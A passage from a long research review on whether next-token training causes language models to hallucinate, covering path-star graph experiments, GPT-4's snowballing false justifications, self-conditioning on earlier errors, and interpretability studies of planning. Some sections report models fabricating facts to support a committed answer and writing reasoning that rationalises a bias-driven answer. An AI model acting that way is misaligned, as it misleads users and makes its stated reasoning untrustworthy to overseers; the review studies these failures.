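| 5 | 5 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

Reversing the order of the answer turns one hard decision into a series of easy lookups, and the reversed model almost never fails. It still writes one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones, so the inability to revise can't explain the standard model's failures.

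Teacherless training had more mixed results, succeeding in only five of the 18 combinations of three models and six graph shapes. Four of the successes were with GPT-2 large, and none were with Mamba. In most of the failures, the model couldn't even fit the training data, probably because no shortcut was available. To succeed, the model had to work out the whole path internally before writing its first node. On graphs with five branches, GPT-2 large learned the later nodes first, as we would expect if it was learning to trace the path back from the goal.

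The same pattern appeared, but less strongly, in three-digit addition. The first digit of a sum can depend on carries from the digits to its right, so writing it first requires some lookahead. A small transformer learned fastest when it wrote the answer backwards and slowest when it wrote it in the usual order, with teacherless training in between.

Other studies have found the same contrast with different training methods. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that models solve the star graph when they learn to predict several tokens at once. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained a model to fill in any hidden part of a sequence from any visible part, and it found the right path every time on graphs with two branches. Adding reversed copies of the training sequences to ordinary left-to-right training left accuracy at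 49%, which suggests that practice in the easy direction did not carry over to the hard one.

No single order suits every kind of text. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) found that models that could fill in positions in any order solved the star graph, but only filling in the path from its end gave them a reliable signal to learn from, and some runs stalled. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (2025) found that models did steadily worse on ordinary prose the further their training order departed from left to right.

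### Why backtracking cannot supply the missing step

Backtracking can correct occasional slips, but the path-star failure isn't one. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave a standard model the right first node, it wrote the rest of the path almost perfectly, even on paths of 40 nodes, so the errors came from the first choice rather than building up along the way.

A checker that examines one step at a time would not catch a path down the wrong branch, since every edge in it is real. Beam search would not help either. If a model gives each of five branches a probability of about 0.2 and then follows the chosen branch with near certainty, each complete path also has a probability of about 0.2, so the right path is no more probable than the others.

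A program could still check where each finished path ends and have the model try again until it reaches the goal. With five branches, this would take five attempts on average. But the program would do the search, and the model would contribute only random guesses and the ability to follow edges. This matters more in larger problems. Ten successive choices among five options give nearly ten million possible routes, with no feedback until the end of each one. A model that had learned even roughly which choices were promising would make the search far shorter.

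### How much depends on the training data

Arvid Frydenlund of the University of Toronto, the most persistent critic of the path-star result, began by reproducing it with two million training graphs in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (2024). In the standard version, none of the 11 runs for each number of branches succeeded, but every run succeeded when the paths were reversed. The paper also proves that a left-to-right transformer can represent a correct solution, so the difficulty is in learning it.

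Some of that difficulty came from how the researchers presented the graph. When Frydenlund shuffled whole branches but kept the edges within each branch in order, and put the question before the graph, every run succeeded. The question's position matters because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so if the goal comes last, the model has to process all the edges before it has the goal. However, keeping the edges in order also creates a shortcut. The first node of a branch always sits a fixed distance before the goal, so the model can find it by position without following any edges. When the edges were shuffled, putting the question first was not enough.

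Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then got left-to-right transformers to learn the shuffled version with teacher forcing. The unmodified task remained unlearnable, even with a constant supply of new graphs that had only nine nodes each. But several small changes made it learnable, at least on small graphs:

- hiding or replacing some of the revealed nodes during training
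- choosing the goal from anywhere along a branch instead of only from its end
- mixing branches of different lengths
- training on a certain kind of branching tree, then testing on stars

Frydenlund argues that all these changes break the task into easier parts. In the example graph, a model might have to find the path from 7 to 8 in one training example and the path from 7 to 1 in another. The first path requires no backward steps and the second requires one, so the model can learn them in turn before it attempts the path to 6. The Clever Hans cheat is still available when the goal varies in this way, yet the model learns the first step anyway. The cheat alone therefore doesn't cause the failure, which occurs when the training data also lack easier cases from which the model could learn the same skill.

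Frydenlund and Bachmann and Nagarajan both blame the loss of intermediate supervision, but they disagree about how often ordinary training data lack it. Frydenlund considers the failure fragile and doubts that it extends to complex tasks, but none of the 2025 paper's methods worked well as the graphs grew. Its success with small graphs refutes the claim that teacher forcing can't teach this kind of lookahead, but doesn't show that teacher forcing does so efficiently.

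### How far ahead models learn to look

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many steps of lookahead models can learn without easier examples. Each model trained on branches of a single length. It had to name only the first node after the centre, with no written reasoning, so it could not copy from a revealed path.

A small transformer learned to look ahead three steps but failed at four, and making it larger did not help. This fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's original result, since the shortest paths they tested had five nodes, which means four steps after the centre. Two much larger models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, reached five steps after further training on the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached seven with worked examples in the prompt and its hidden reasoning switched off. These depths are generous, because a model passed a depth if it did detectably better than chance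 with any one of the tested numbers of branches. Extra size mostly helped models handle more branches.

Models could carry out deeper searches than they could learn from deep problems alone. None learned anything when trained directly on six, seven or eight steps, but some that had learned to solve shorter problems beat chance at eight. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers trained on both shallow and deep problems managed searches of at least 15 steps. This supports Frydenlund's view that whether models learn the harder problems depends on having easier ones in training.

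When the models could write out the backward path before answering, they solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. Writing the steps both taught them the method explicitly and gave them more forward passes to carry it out, so the experiment doesn't separate the two benefits.

### When the graph is stored in the weights

All of these experiments put the graph in the prompt. A chatbot that answers a factual question without looking anything up must instead rely on what it stored in its parameters, or weights, during training. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, adapted the path-star task to test this kind of recall. They trained a model on the individual edges of one huge graph, in both directions, until it had memorised them. They also trained it on the complete paths to some of the branch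 ends, then tested it by giving it the end of a branch whose complete path it had not seen.

Ordinary next-token training succeeded here. On graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, both transformers and Mamba predicted the first step of unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy. A random guess on a graph with 10,000 branches would be right one time in 10,000. The models could learn the first step even when they trained on no other part of the path. GPT-2 large had failed at this same task with tiny graphs in its prompt.

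The explanation seems to lie in how the models stored the graph. A network represents each node as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a position in space. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that training placed the two ends of a branch close together, although no edge joined them directly. A model could therefore choose the first step by picking the neighbour of the centre that was nearest to the goal. If the positions were arbitrary, it would have to follow the edges one by one from the goal to the centre. A similar arrangement emerged when the models trained only on single edges, without any paths. The researchers do not fully know why this happens, as they acknowledge in the paper's title.

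This weakens any argument directly from the original failure to factual hallucination. A model may fail to search a list it has just read and still have quick access to distant connections among facts it has memorised. But the experiment gave every model complete and consistent data about a very regular graph. The researchers also note that this kind of memory may produce false associations, since it places things close together that never appeared together in training. A hallucination caused by such an association would come from how the model stores facts, and looking further ahead would not necessarily prevent it.

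### From graphs to prose

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the failure extends to stories. In their example, Alex and Bob are friends who want to defeat an evil king. Bob turns on Alex, loses the fight and reveals as he dies that he was a double agent who had failed on purpose. An author has to plan this revelation before writing the betrayal. During training, however, the model sees the betrayal first and can use it to predict the revelation. They conjecture that the model would therefore never learn to plan the twist, and would write arbitrary conflicts that it then has to resolve in contrived ways.

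This conjecture closely resembles the causal claim about hallucination, but they did not test it. They also say it is unclear whether the failure affects everyday text, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. The words in a story give many clues to what will follow, unlike the meaningless numbers in a path-star graph. A large collection of stories also contains short, simple cases of planning, such as a joke with its punchline in the next sentence. These could serve as the easier examples that Frydenlund found so helpful.

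The graph models' mistakes also differ from typical hallucinations. A model that takes the wrong branch goes on to list real edges and arrives at the wrong node. It does not invent an edge to reach the goal, the way GPT-4 invented a degree for John P. Hale. This is closer to a planning error. The experiments show how training can lead a model to choose its first step without looking ahead, but they do not show that the model will then fabricate facts to justify that choice.

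These experiments do show that a model can predict almost every token well and still fail at the one that matters. With ten branches, the standard models learned every step of the path except the first, and about nine in ten of their answers were wrong. An average over all tokens would make such a model look much better than it is. If a few tokens in ordinary prose also determine whether a statement can be true, a good average score on next-token prediction is weak evidence that a model chooses those tokens well.

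Kitouni and colleagues studied something closer to factual errors, using invented biographies of 10,000 people. A model trained from left to right could give anyone's birth date from their name, but never the name from the birth date. Real text produced the same imbalance. After further training on Wikipedia passages, Mistral 7B correctly answered 21% of questions that followed the order of the text and 5.2% of those that reversed it. The researchers suggest that a model which has memorised a list of footballers and their records may make up a name when someone asks for a player with a particular record. Left-to-right training would have caused that hallucination, but by leaving the model unable to recall the fact in reverse, and looking further ahead would not supply the name.

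The graph models also could not decline to answer, because all their training examples ended in a path. A model that gave ten branches a probability of about 10% each still had to pick one. A chatbot that is equally unsure of a name can say so, but whether it does depends partly on what its developers rewarded, which none of these experiments varied.

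## Experiments on chatbots that answer before working out the answer

Unlike the models trained on star-shaped graphs, chatbots invent facts. Their hallucinations best fit the causal claim when they give an answer before explaining it.

### Early examples from GPT-4

A person asked how many prime numbers lie between 150 and 250 would probably list them and then count them (there are 18). A chatbot that opens its reply with the number has to produce it before writing down any primes. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) used counting primes in a range as an example of poor planning in an early version of GPT-4.

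*Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (2023) describes a similar failure on a harder question. It asked whether some positive whole number n makes n + 1 a multiple of 1, n + 2 a multiple of 2, and so on up to n + 100 and 100. Because every number divides itself, any n divisible by all the numbers from 1 to 100 works, such as their product. GPT-4 said no and offered bogus proofs. When the questioner later suggested a least common multiple, which also works, GPT-4 again began by saying no.

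Examples like this don't reveal whether the opening caused the false proofs, since GPT-4 may simply have lacked the mathematics.

### The snowballing test

To check for ignorance, Zhang and colleagues put the models' false claims back to them in separate conversations. They tested ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- whether a number is prime, using primes between 1,000 and 20,000
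- whether any US senator represented a certain state and attended a certain college
- whether a series of flights connects two cities, given a list of 12 flights among 14 cities

The researchers chose questions that they expected to be too hard for a model to answer in a single pass, and for which justifying a wrong answer would require a specific false claim. However, there are only 2,262 primes below 20,000, so a large model could in principle memorise them. ChatGPT's first token was "Yes" or "No" in 98.4% of replies, and GPT-4's in 95.7%. Most of the other replies committed to an answer within a few tokens, for example with "There is no record of a U.S. Senator".

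One of the numbers was 9677. GPT-4 replied that it was not prime and gave the factorisation 13 × 745. But 13 × 745 is 9685, and dividing 9677 by 13 leaves a remainder of 5. Because 9677 is prime, any factorisation GPT-4 gave to support its answer would have been wrong. In a separate conversation, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

The flight questions produced invented edges, which the path-star experiments had not. For a journey from city F to city I, GPT-4 gave the route F, H, K, G, B, I. Four of the five flights were on the list. GPT-4 made up the fifth, from K to G, which linked a real route out of F to a real route into I. In a new conversation with the same list, it said there was no flight from K to G.

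The researchers extracted the false claims from all the wrong answers and put them to the model that had made them in this way. They also asked the original questions again with "Let's think step by step" added, which made the models reason before answering.

| Questions | Model | Wrong answers out of 500 | False claims the model later rejected | Wrong answers when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
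| Primes | ChatGPT | 339 | 36.9% | 2 |
| Primes | GPT-4 | 374 | 92.5% | 37 |
| Senators | ChatGPT | 153 | 68.6% | 0 |
| Senators | GPT-4 | 435 | 74.3% | 0 |
| Flights | ChatGPT | 410 | 96.6% | 139 |
| Flights | GPT-4 | 442 | 94.3% | 21 |

Averaged over the three sets, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. (For ChatGPT's false claims about senators, the paper also gives a count of 98 out of 153, which is 64% rather than the reported 68.6%.) Missing knowledge can't easily explain a false claim that the same model rejects a moment later. However, ChatGPT accepted most of its false factorisations, so those errors were not snowballing by the paper's definition.

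A further weakness of the checks on primes is that the right answer is always no, as in "Is 9791 divisible by 13?" A model that tended to say "no" to any question about numbers would therefore get the original question wrong and the check right, even if it could not identify its own mistake. The senator checks are more convincing because they pair a true claim with a false one. In John P. Hale's case, GPT-4 confirmed that he had represented New Hampshire and rejected only the false claim about his degree.

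Random sampling barely helped. At a temperature of 0.9, GPT-4 got 81.7% of the questions wrong, compared with 83.4% under greedy decoding. Its wrong openings were therefore more than slightly likelier than the alternatives, and sampling again would usually not have replaced them. Zhang and colleagues thought beam search might help by keeping a candidate text that did not yet state an answer, but OpenAI's interface did not let them try it.

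### Reasoning before the answer

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced GPT-4's wrong answers from 1,251 to 58 out of 1,500. The model's weights were unchanged, so it had the same stored knowledge both times. This is the best evidence in the study that answering too early caused the errors. But the added words both delayed the model's commitment to an answer and gave it many more passes in which to work the answer out, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

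When GPT-4 reasoned before answering, the number of false claims that it made and later rejected fell from 1,086 to 55. Zhang and colleagues stress that snowballing remained in about 95% of the cases that GPT-4 still got wrong, but there were only 58 such cases.

The remaining errors show that ChatGPT can also commit to a false claim partway through its reasoning, with the same effect as a false "Yes" at the start. In one reply, it wrote that three flights left city E, although the list contained only two, and its next step used the invented flight to city C. ChatGPT rejected that flight when the researchers asked about it separately.

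### One right answer for each set

The right answer was "yes" to every question about primes and "no" to every question about senators or flights, so a bias towards one word could produce very high error rates. A model that always answered "no" would get all 500 prime questions wrong, but it would get them all right if the numbers were composite.

This also happened to Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), who used the same primes to compare the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* GPT-4's accuracy on the 500 primes fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a response essay, added 500 composite numbers with no factors below 30. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither was good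 at telling them apart.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own, making a balanced test of 1,000 numbers. The June version labelled 98.7% of the numbers composite and scored 51.1%, close to chance. It did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and its replies averaged 3.9 characters. The March version followed the instruction and scored 84.0%, compared with 59.6% when it answered directly. Reasoning first therefore helped on this test too, though much less than on Zhang and colleagues' primes.

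Even that gain is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues chose their composites at random, so more than half would have been even and easy to spot. The essay also found that GPT-4 often listed the possible divisors and stated that none divided the number, without trying any.

GPT-4's error rate of 75% on Zhang and colleagues' primes thus mostly reflects the direction of its guesses. If it had called composites "not prime" equally often, it would have scored 50% on a balanced set. This is compatible with the causal claim, since a model that can't work out an answer in time has to guess, and its guesses may favor one answer. But the evidence of snowballing comes from the false claims that the models later rejected, especially those about senators and flights, and not from the high error rates alone.

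A wrong opening answer doesn't always lead to a false justification, either. When Chen and colleagues asked the March version of GPT-3.5 whether 17077 was prime, it began with "No", then went through possible divisors and correctly concluded that the number was prime. The June version usually reasoned before answering, and its accuracy on the study's 1,000 numbers was 76.2%, up from 49.6% in March.

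Biases of this kind persisted after GPT-4's release. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested 15 leading models, including some that reason at length before answering, and found that they often favoured an answer because of how a question was worded, then wrote reasoning to justify it. The models may have recalled different facts on different occasions, but the paper argues that this does not explain the whole pattern.

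### Tests on newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of Zhang and colleagues' three sets on models from 2025 or 2026, but newer experiments have tested parts of the pattern. In *Thinking Out of Order* (2026), telling a Qwen model to answer before reasoning cut its accuracy by up to about 67% in relative terms, which would take a model from 60% to about 20%.

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) found almost no such effect in fact-checking. Qwen3-8B scored 89.5% when it gave its verdict first and 88.0% when it gave its justification first. Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.7% and 72.5% respectively. The researchers attributed the small differences to the low complexity of the task. Answering first seems to do most harm when a model has to calculate the answer, and little when it can recognise the answer at once, as it can for many factual questions.

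Researchers can also commit a model to an answer artificially. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that researchers could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. When they altered this activity to push the model towards a wrong answer, the model changed its answer. In some cases it invented facts to support the new answer. In others the answer did not follow from the facts it stated, and quite often the facts were false and the answer did not follow from them either.

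This is direct evidence that a commitment can cause fabrication. But the commitment was in the network before the model wrote any of its reasoning, so the model's inability to revise written tokens could not have caused the commitment. Letting this model reason first did not guarantee that it would reach its answer by reasoning.

Invented facts can also come before the answer and cause it. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) gave reasoning models a graph and asked whether they could colour its points so that no two connected points shared a colour. Every model whose reasoning the researchers could read sometimes invented connections. Sometimes a model wrongly said the colouring was impossible, but would have been right if the connections it invented had existed. These connections supported the wrong answer, as GPT-4's invented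 flights did, but here they probably also led to it. The models corrected some invented connections before answering.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes something closer to snowballing. While reasoning about a question, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrote that a man had "been recognized by AAAI", an association of AI researchers, "maybe in 2005". It then made up details to support the guess. When the researchers let the model reason for longer, wrong answers appeared earlier in the reasoning and came up more often afterwards.

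*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how often one unsupported claim follows another in long factual answers. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous one was. This ratio grew with model size, but larger models made far fewer unsupported claims whether or not the previous claim was supported. After a supported claim, the next was unsupported 29% of the time in the largest model and 74% in the smallest. The ratios imply rates of about 50% and 80% after an unsupported claim.

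Some of this clustering would occur without snowballing, because neighbouring claims are often about the same obscure subject. Chakrabarti found the same pattern in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, but this only partly rules out that explanation. A further experiment used a stronger model as a guide. Where the two models disagreed sharply about the next token, a program made the tokens with the most unusual disagreement less likely, while keeping the average disagreement the same. Applying this only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the second fabrications. The text between the claims therefore seems to carry errors forward, although the stronger model may also have contributed knowledge that the weaker one lacked.

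A false statement can mislead a model even if someone else wrote it. *PHRBench* (2026) added either true or false background statements to questions about science and programming. Accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower with the false statements, on average over 18 models, and 16.9 points lower for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The models had not written the false statements themselves, so when a model sticks to its own earlier answer, this may partly reflect a general tendency to rely on whatever is in the context.

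### Right answers among the first tokens

Yeom and colleagues examined how models choose the opening of an answer, whereas snowballing concerns what a model writes after a wrong opening. They asked how often models answered wrongly when the right answer had a substantial probability.

Nine instruction-tuned models each answered 3,000 trivia questions. For every question, the researchers collected the accepted names of the answer, typically 5 to 20, and varied their capitalization and spacing. They then added up the probabilities that the model gave to the first tokens of these versions at the start of its reply. If the total was at least 0.2 and the final answer was wrong, they counted a commitment failure.

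The share of wrong answers that were commitment failures rose with model size, from 16% in the smallest Qwen and Llama models to 41% in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 47% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The share still rose with size when the researchers moved the threshold to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.4. They conclude that larger models "misfire more often on what they know".

But different answers can share a first token, as Adam Smith and Adam Levine do. Of the 780 commitment failures in the largest Llama model, 610 began with a token that fitted the right answer. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot show whether the model favoured the right answer in these cases.

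They tried to narrow this down by looking at the second token. In 83% of the 610 cases, the first two tokens both matched an accepted name. One of their illustrations is an answer of "George Washington Carver" when the right answer is George Washington. This is puzzling because they marked answers by looking for matching text. If their program accepted any answer that contained the right name, it would have marked "George Washington Carver" as correct. The illustrations therefore leave it unclear what most of these errors were.

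In the cleaner cases, the model's first token could not begin the right answer, as when it wrote "Mos" instead of "Saint". These cases made up 2.9% to 10.2% of wrong answers, depending on the model, and their share also tended to rise with model size. The largest Llama model produced 170 of them.

Even in these cases, the right answer rarely lost because its probability was split among several spellings, as in the Saint Basil's example. In the two largest instruction-tuned models, the wrong token typically had about one and a half times the probability of all the right tokens together. Yeom and colleagues tried grouping different spellings of the same answer before choosing the most probable answer. This corrected only 2.4% of the cleaner cases (about four answers) in the largest Llama model and 1.8% (about two) in the largest Qwen model.

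Most of the cleaner cases thus look like ordinary uncertainty. If a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a wrong answer and 0.3 to the right one, it has some information about the right answer but will still choose the wrong one, however carefully it adds up the possibilities. Looking ahead would help only if it gave the model new grounds for preferring the right answer.

Yeom and colleagues blame instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Tuning does seem to make models more decisive. In the cleaner cases, the wrong token's average probability rose from 0.33 in the smallest tuned Llama model to 0.49 in the largest, compared with a rise from 0.26 to 0.33 in the untuned models. But the overall share of commitment failures also rose in untuned Llama models, from 18% to 40%, so tuning can't fully explain the increase with size.

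The results for answers in full sentences are unclear because the paper's main text conflicts with an appendix. The main text reports that the right answer had an average probability of 0.77 at the decisive token of wrong replies, but the appendix reports that it had almost no probability there.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A model can also become less accurate because its earlier text contains mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, called this self-conditioning and studied it with a running sum. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the result. If "grape" stands for 14 and "chair" for −6, the right replies are 14 and then 8.

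The task needs no outside knowledge and no planning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn when they answered without written reasoning. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, unlike the constant error rate in LeCun's compounding argument.

This measure did not penalize a model for carrying forward an earlier mistake. If the model reported 9 instead of 8 and the next word was worth 20, a reply of 29 counted as correct. The fall in accuracy therefore came from new mistakes, which models made either because the conversation had become long or because it contained earlier mistakes.

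To separate the two explanations, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier replies so that a chosen fraction of the totals were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. When the history contained no errors, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone had some effect. But accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors in a conversation of the same length.

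Making the models bigger solved only the first problem. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they still got worse as more errors were planted in it. The researchers suspect that a model trained to continue text treats a history full of mistakes as a pattern to continue. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, which may be why size did not help.

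In snowballing, once GPT-4 had said that 9677 was not prime, it could stay consistent only by offering a false factorisation. In self-conditioning, however, a model that has a wrong total in a running sum can still do the next addition correctly without contradicting itself, so consistency with an earlier claim can't explain the new mistakes.

Ordinary models still showed self-conditioning when asked to reason step by step, and asking them to check their answers did not remove it completely. The versions of Qwen3 trained to think before answering did not show it. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

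Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task correctly rather than to continue the text. Or earlier turns may have influenced each new turn less, because the models' past reasoning was no longer in the conversation and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Removing the earlier history also reduced self-conditioning in ordinary models, which supports the second reason but does not rule out the first.

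A follow-up from October 2026, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), examined how a single error persists. Serval had Qwen3-8B process a long series of records without thinking first. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code, add two numbers and flag any code it had already seen. After about 100 records, Serval edited one of the model's own replies to make the count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number without correcting it. When Serval stated the true count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

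This is weaker evidence of self-conditioning than it may seem, because the task required the model to carry the count forward, and each new count was correctly one more than the last. Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, none of these steps would be a mistake. The result does show how much the model relied on what it had already written.

A single correction was less reliable than repeated ones. In another experiment, Serval put irrelevant text before each message, which made the count go wrong in most runs. After one reminder of the true count, given just after the first error, 5 of 15 runs stayed wrong and another 4 recovered for a while before going wrong again.

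Serval also found that some errors become more common late in a run even when there are no earlier mistakes to imitate. Among steps with no earlier error of any kind in the run, the model made 3 mistakes in flagging repeated codes over 2,682 steps in the first half of the runs, and 5 over 385 steps in the second half. A second machine gave similar numbers. Self-conditioning can't explain this increase, but its size is very uncertain because there were only five late errors on each machine.

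## The search for plans inside models

When GPT-4 began a reply with "Yes", its output did not show whether the network already represented the name that would follow. Researchers can look for such representations in models whose internals they can inspect. The results bear on the second premise of the causal claim, that a model picks a token without establishing that the resulting text can be completed truthfully. A network cannot establish anything about an ending it has not represented before writing the opening. Some networks do represent endings early, at least for rhymes and a few other things.

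### Probing, patching and feature circuits

At each token, every layer of a transformer produces a long list of numbers, which researchers call a hidden state. Later layers use it to process that token and the ones after it. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict something from hidden states alone, such as the word that will end the next line of a poem. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the hidden states contain information about that word, though the model may not use it.

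Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects what the model writes next. Suppose one prompt is a line of verse ending in "fright" and another is the same line ending in "fear". Researchers run the model on both, copy a hidden state from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, and let the model write the next line. If that line rhymes with "fear", the copied state affects the choice of rhyme. Steering is similar, but researchers add a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state, often the average difference between the states for two kinds of prompt. Either method can also push a model into behaviour it would not show on its own.

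Researchers use feature circuits to try to explain how the model uses the information. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by building a partial substitute for the network out of 30 million features, many of which respond to a single recognisable concept. They then traced which features strengthened which others. When the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones in the real model changed its answer to "Sacramento".

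The substitute only approximates the network, and it doesn't explain why the model attends to some earlier tokens rather than others. The method gave the researchers a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. The circuits are therefore good evidence that a mechanism exists in a model, but poor evidence of how often the model uses it.

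### Why decoding a later word is not enough

Hanna and Ameisen argue that decoding a later word from a model's hidden states doesn't show that the model planned it. Their example is a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could read many future tokens from its hidden states because the output is so predictable, but the model needs no plan to continue the series.

An earlier study by Dong and colleagues had treated successful probing as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen also tested models on stories, giving them the first sentence of a children's story and asking for one more sentence that introduced an animal. A probe could often predict which of four common animals the model would choose from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. The researchers then replaced those states, at every layer, with states from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched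 to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually its choice did not change.

This intervention changed only one position, so the models may have recomputed the animal from the rest of the prompt. Still, the information the probe decoded at that position seldom determined the animal. The sentences themselves also showed little sign of planning. For example, in "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", the adjectives would suit many other animals.

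Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a lead-up that suits the word. Suppose a model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" already represents "Austin" when it reaches "Texas". If that representation later causes it to write "Austin", the model has planned forward. But it has not planned backward, because it would have written "is" even without that representation.

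According to the causal claim, models hallucinate because they choose openings without regard to how they could end, so the claim mostly concerns backward planning. A model that represented a name early but opened with "Yes" whether or not a suitable name existed would have the same problem as a model with no plan.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues found both kinds of planning in a couplet. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise, looking for a word that rhymed and made sense only when it reached the end of the line.

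Changing these features at the line break changed the final word, while the same intervention at other positions had no effect. The features also influenced the words leading up to the final one. When the model wrote "like", the "rabbit" features promoted other features that are active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" and wrote different words before it.

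The researchers then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After a line about the moon's "gentle light", the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line doesn't rhyme, but its earlier words lead naturally to "green".

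The 70% figure measures how reliably the model followed a plan that researchers had given it, not how often it made its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or the substitute network may have lacked the relevant features. Still, the couplet shows that next-token training can produce a model that plans a line around its ending.

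### Planning "an accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in Alibaba's openly available Qwen-3 models, but tested for a much shorter plan, the one needed to write "an" before "accountant". The test contained 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records", of which 105 needed "an".

All the models usually wrote "a" when it was right. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, wrote "a" every time, even when "an" was right. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did better, but of the five models the researchers analysed internally, only the largest, with 14 billion, wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Switching off this model's features for the planned word made it less likely to write "an". Where models had failed, strengthening their features for the planned word fivefold made "an" much more likely,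 even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. These models seem to have the beginnings of the mechanism, but too few of the features were active when they failed.

Planning mattered when the right word was "an", but neither intervention had much effect on descriptions that needed "a". Since "a" is far more common in English, a model can write it by default and usually be right.

A second test separated planning from knowledge, using problems such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the right continuation is "is 1". The smallest models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog". They selected the verb without accounting for an answer they could produce one token later. Models with at least 8 billion parameters always produced the right verb.

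The researchers also supplied the wrong verb and let the models finish the sentence. Small models still gave the right number, even though this made the sentence ungrammatical. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models became much less accurate, and after a wrong "is" they tended to write "1" whatever the correct number was. This is a small example of a bad opening producing a false statement, since the same models got the number right when the verb was right. But the researchers had forced the opening on the models, which would otherwise have chosen the other verb. The larger models were thus better than the small ones at choosing a verb that fit the correct number, but they were also more likely to give a false number when the verb they were given didn't fit.

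### Rhymes in open models

Couplets require a longer plan, and Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in them. They gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines to complete as couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. It generally began the second line with little planning. Features that detect an approaching line ending then made it attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match.

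The researchers tested for forward planning by weakening the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthening those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test for backward planning, the researchers took the second lines that models had written under this steering and removed the last word. If the model had shaped those lines around the new rhyme, the lines should have made that rhyme more likely. But with steering still on, the model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after its original line as after the steered one. The exceptions were mostly short phrases, such as "in the night", where a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote the phrase.

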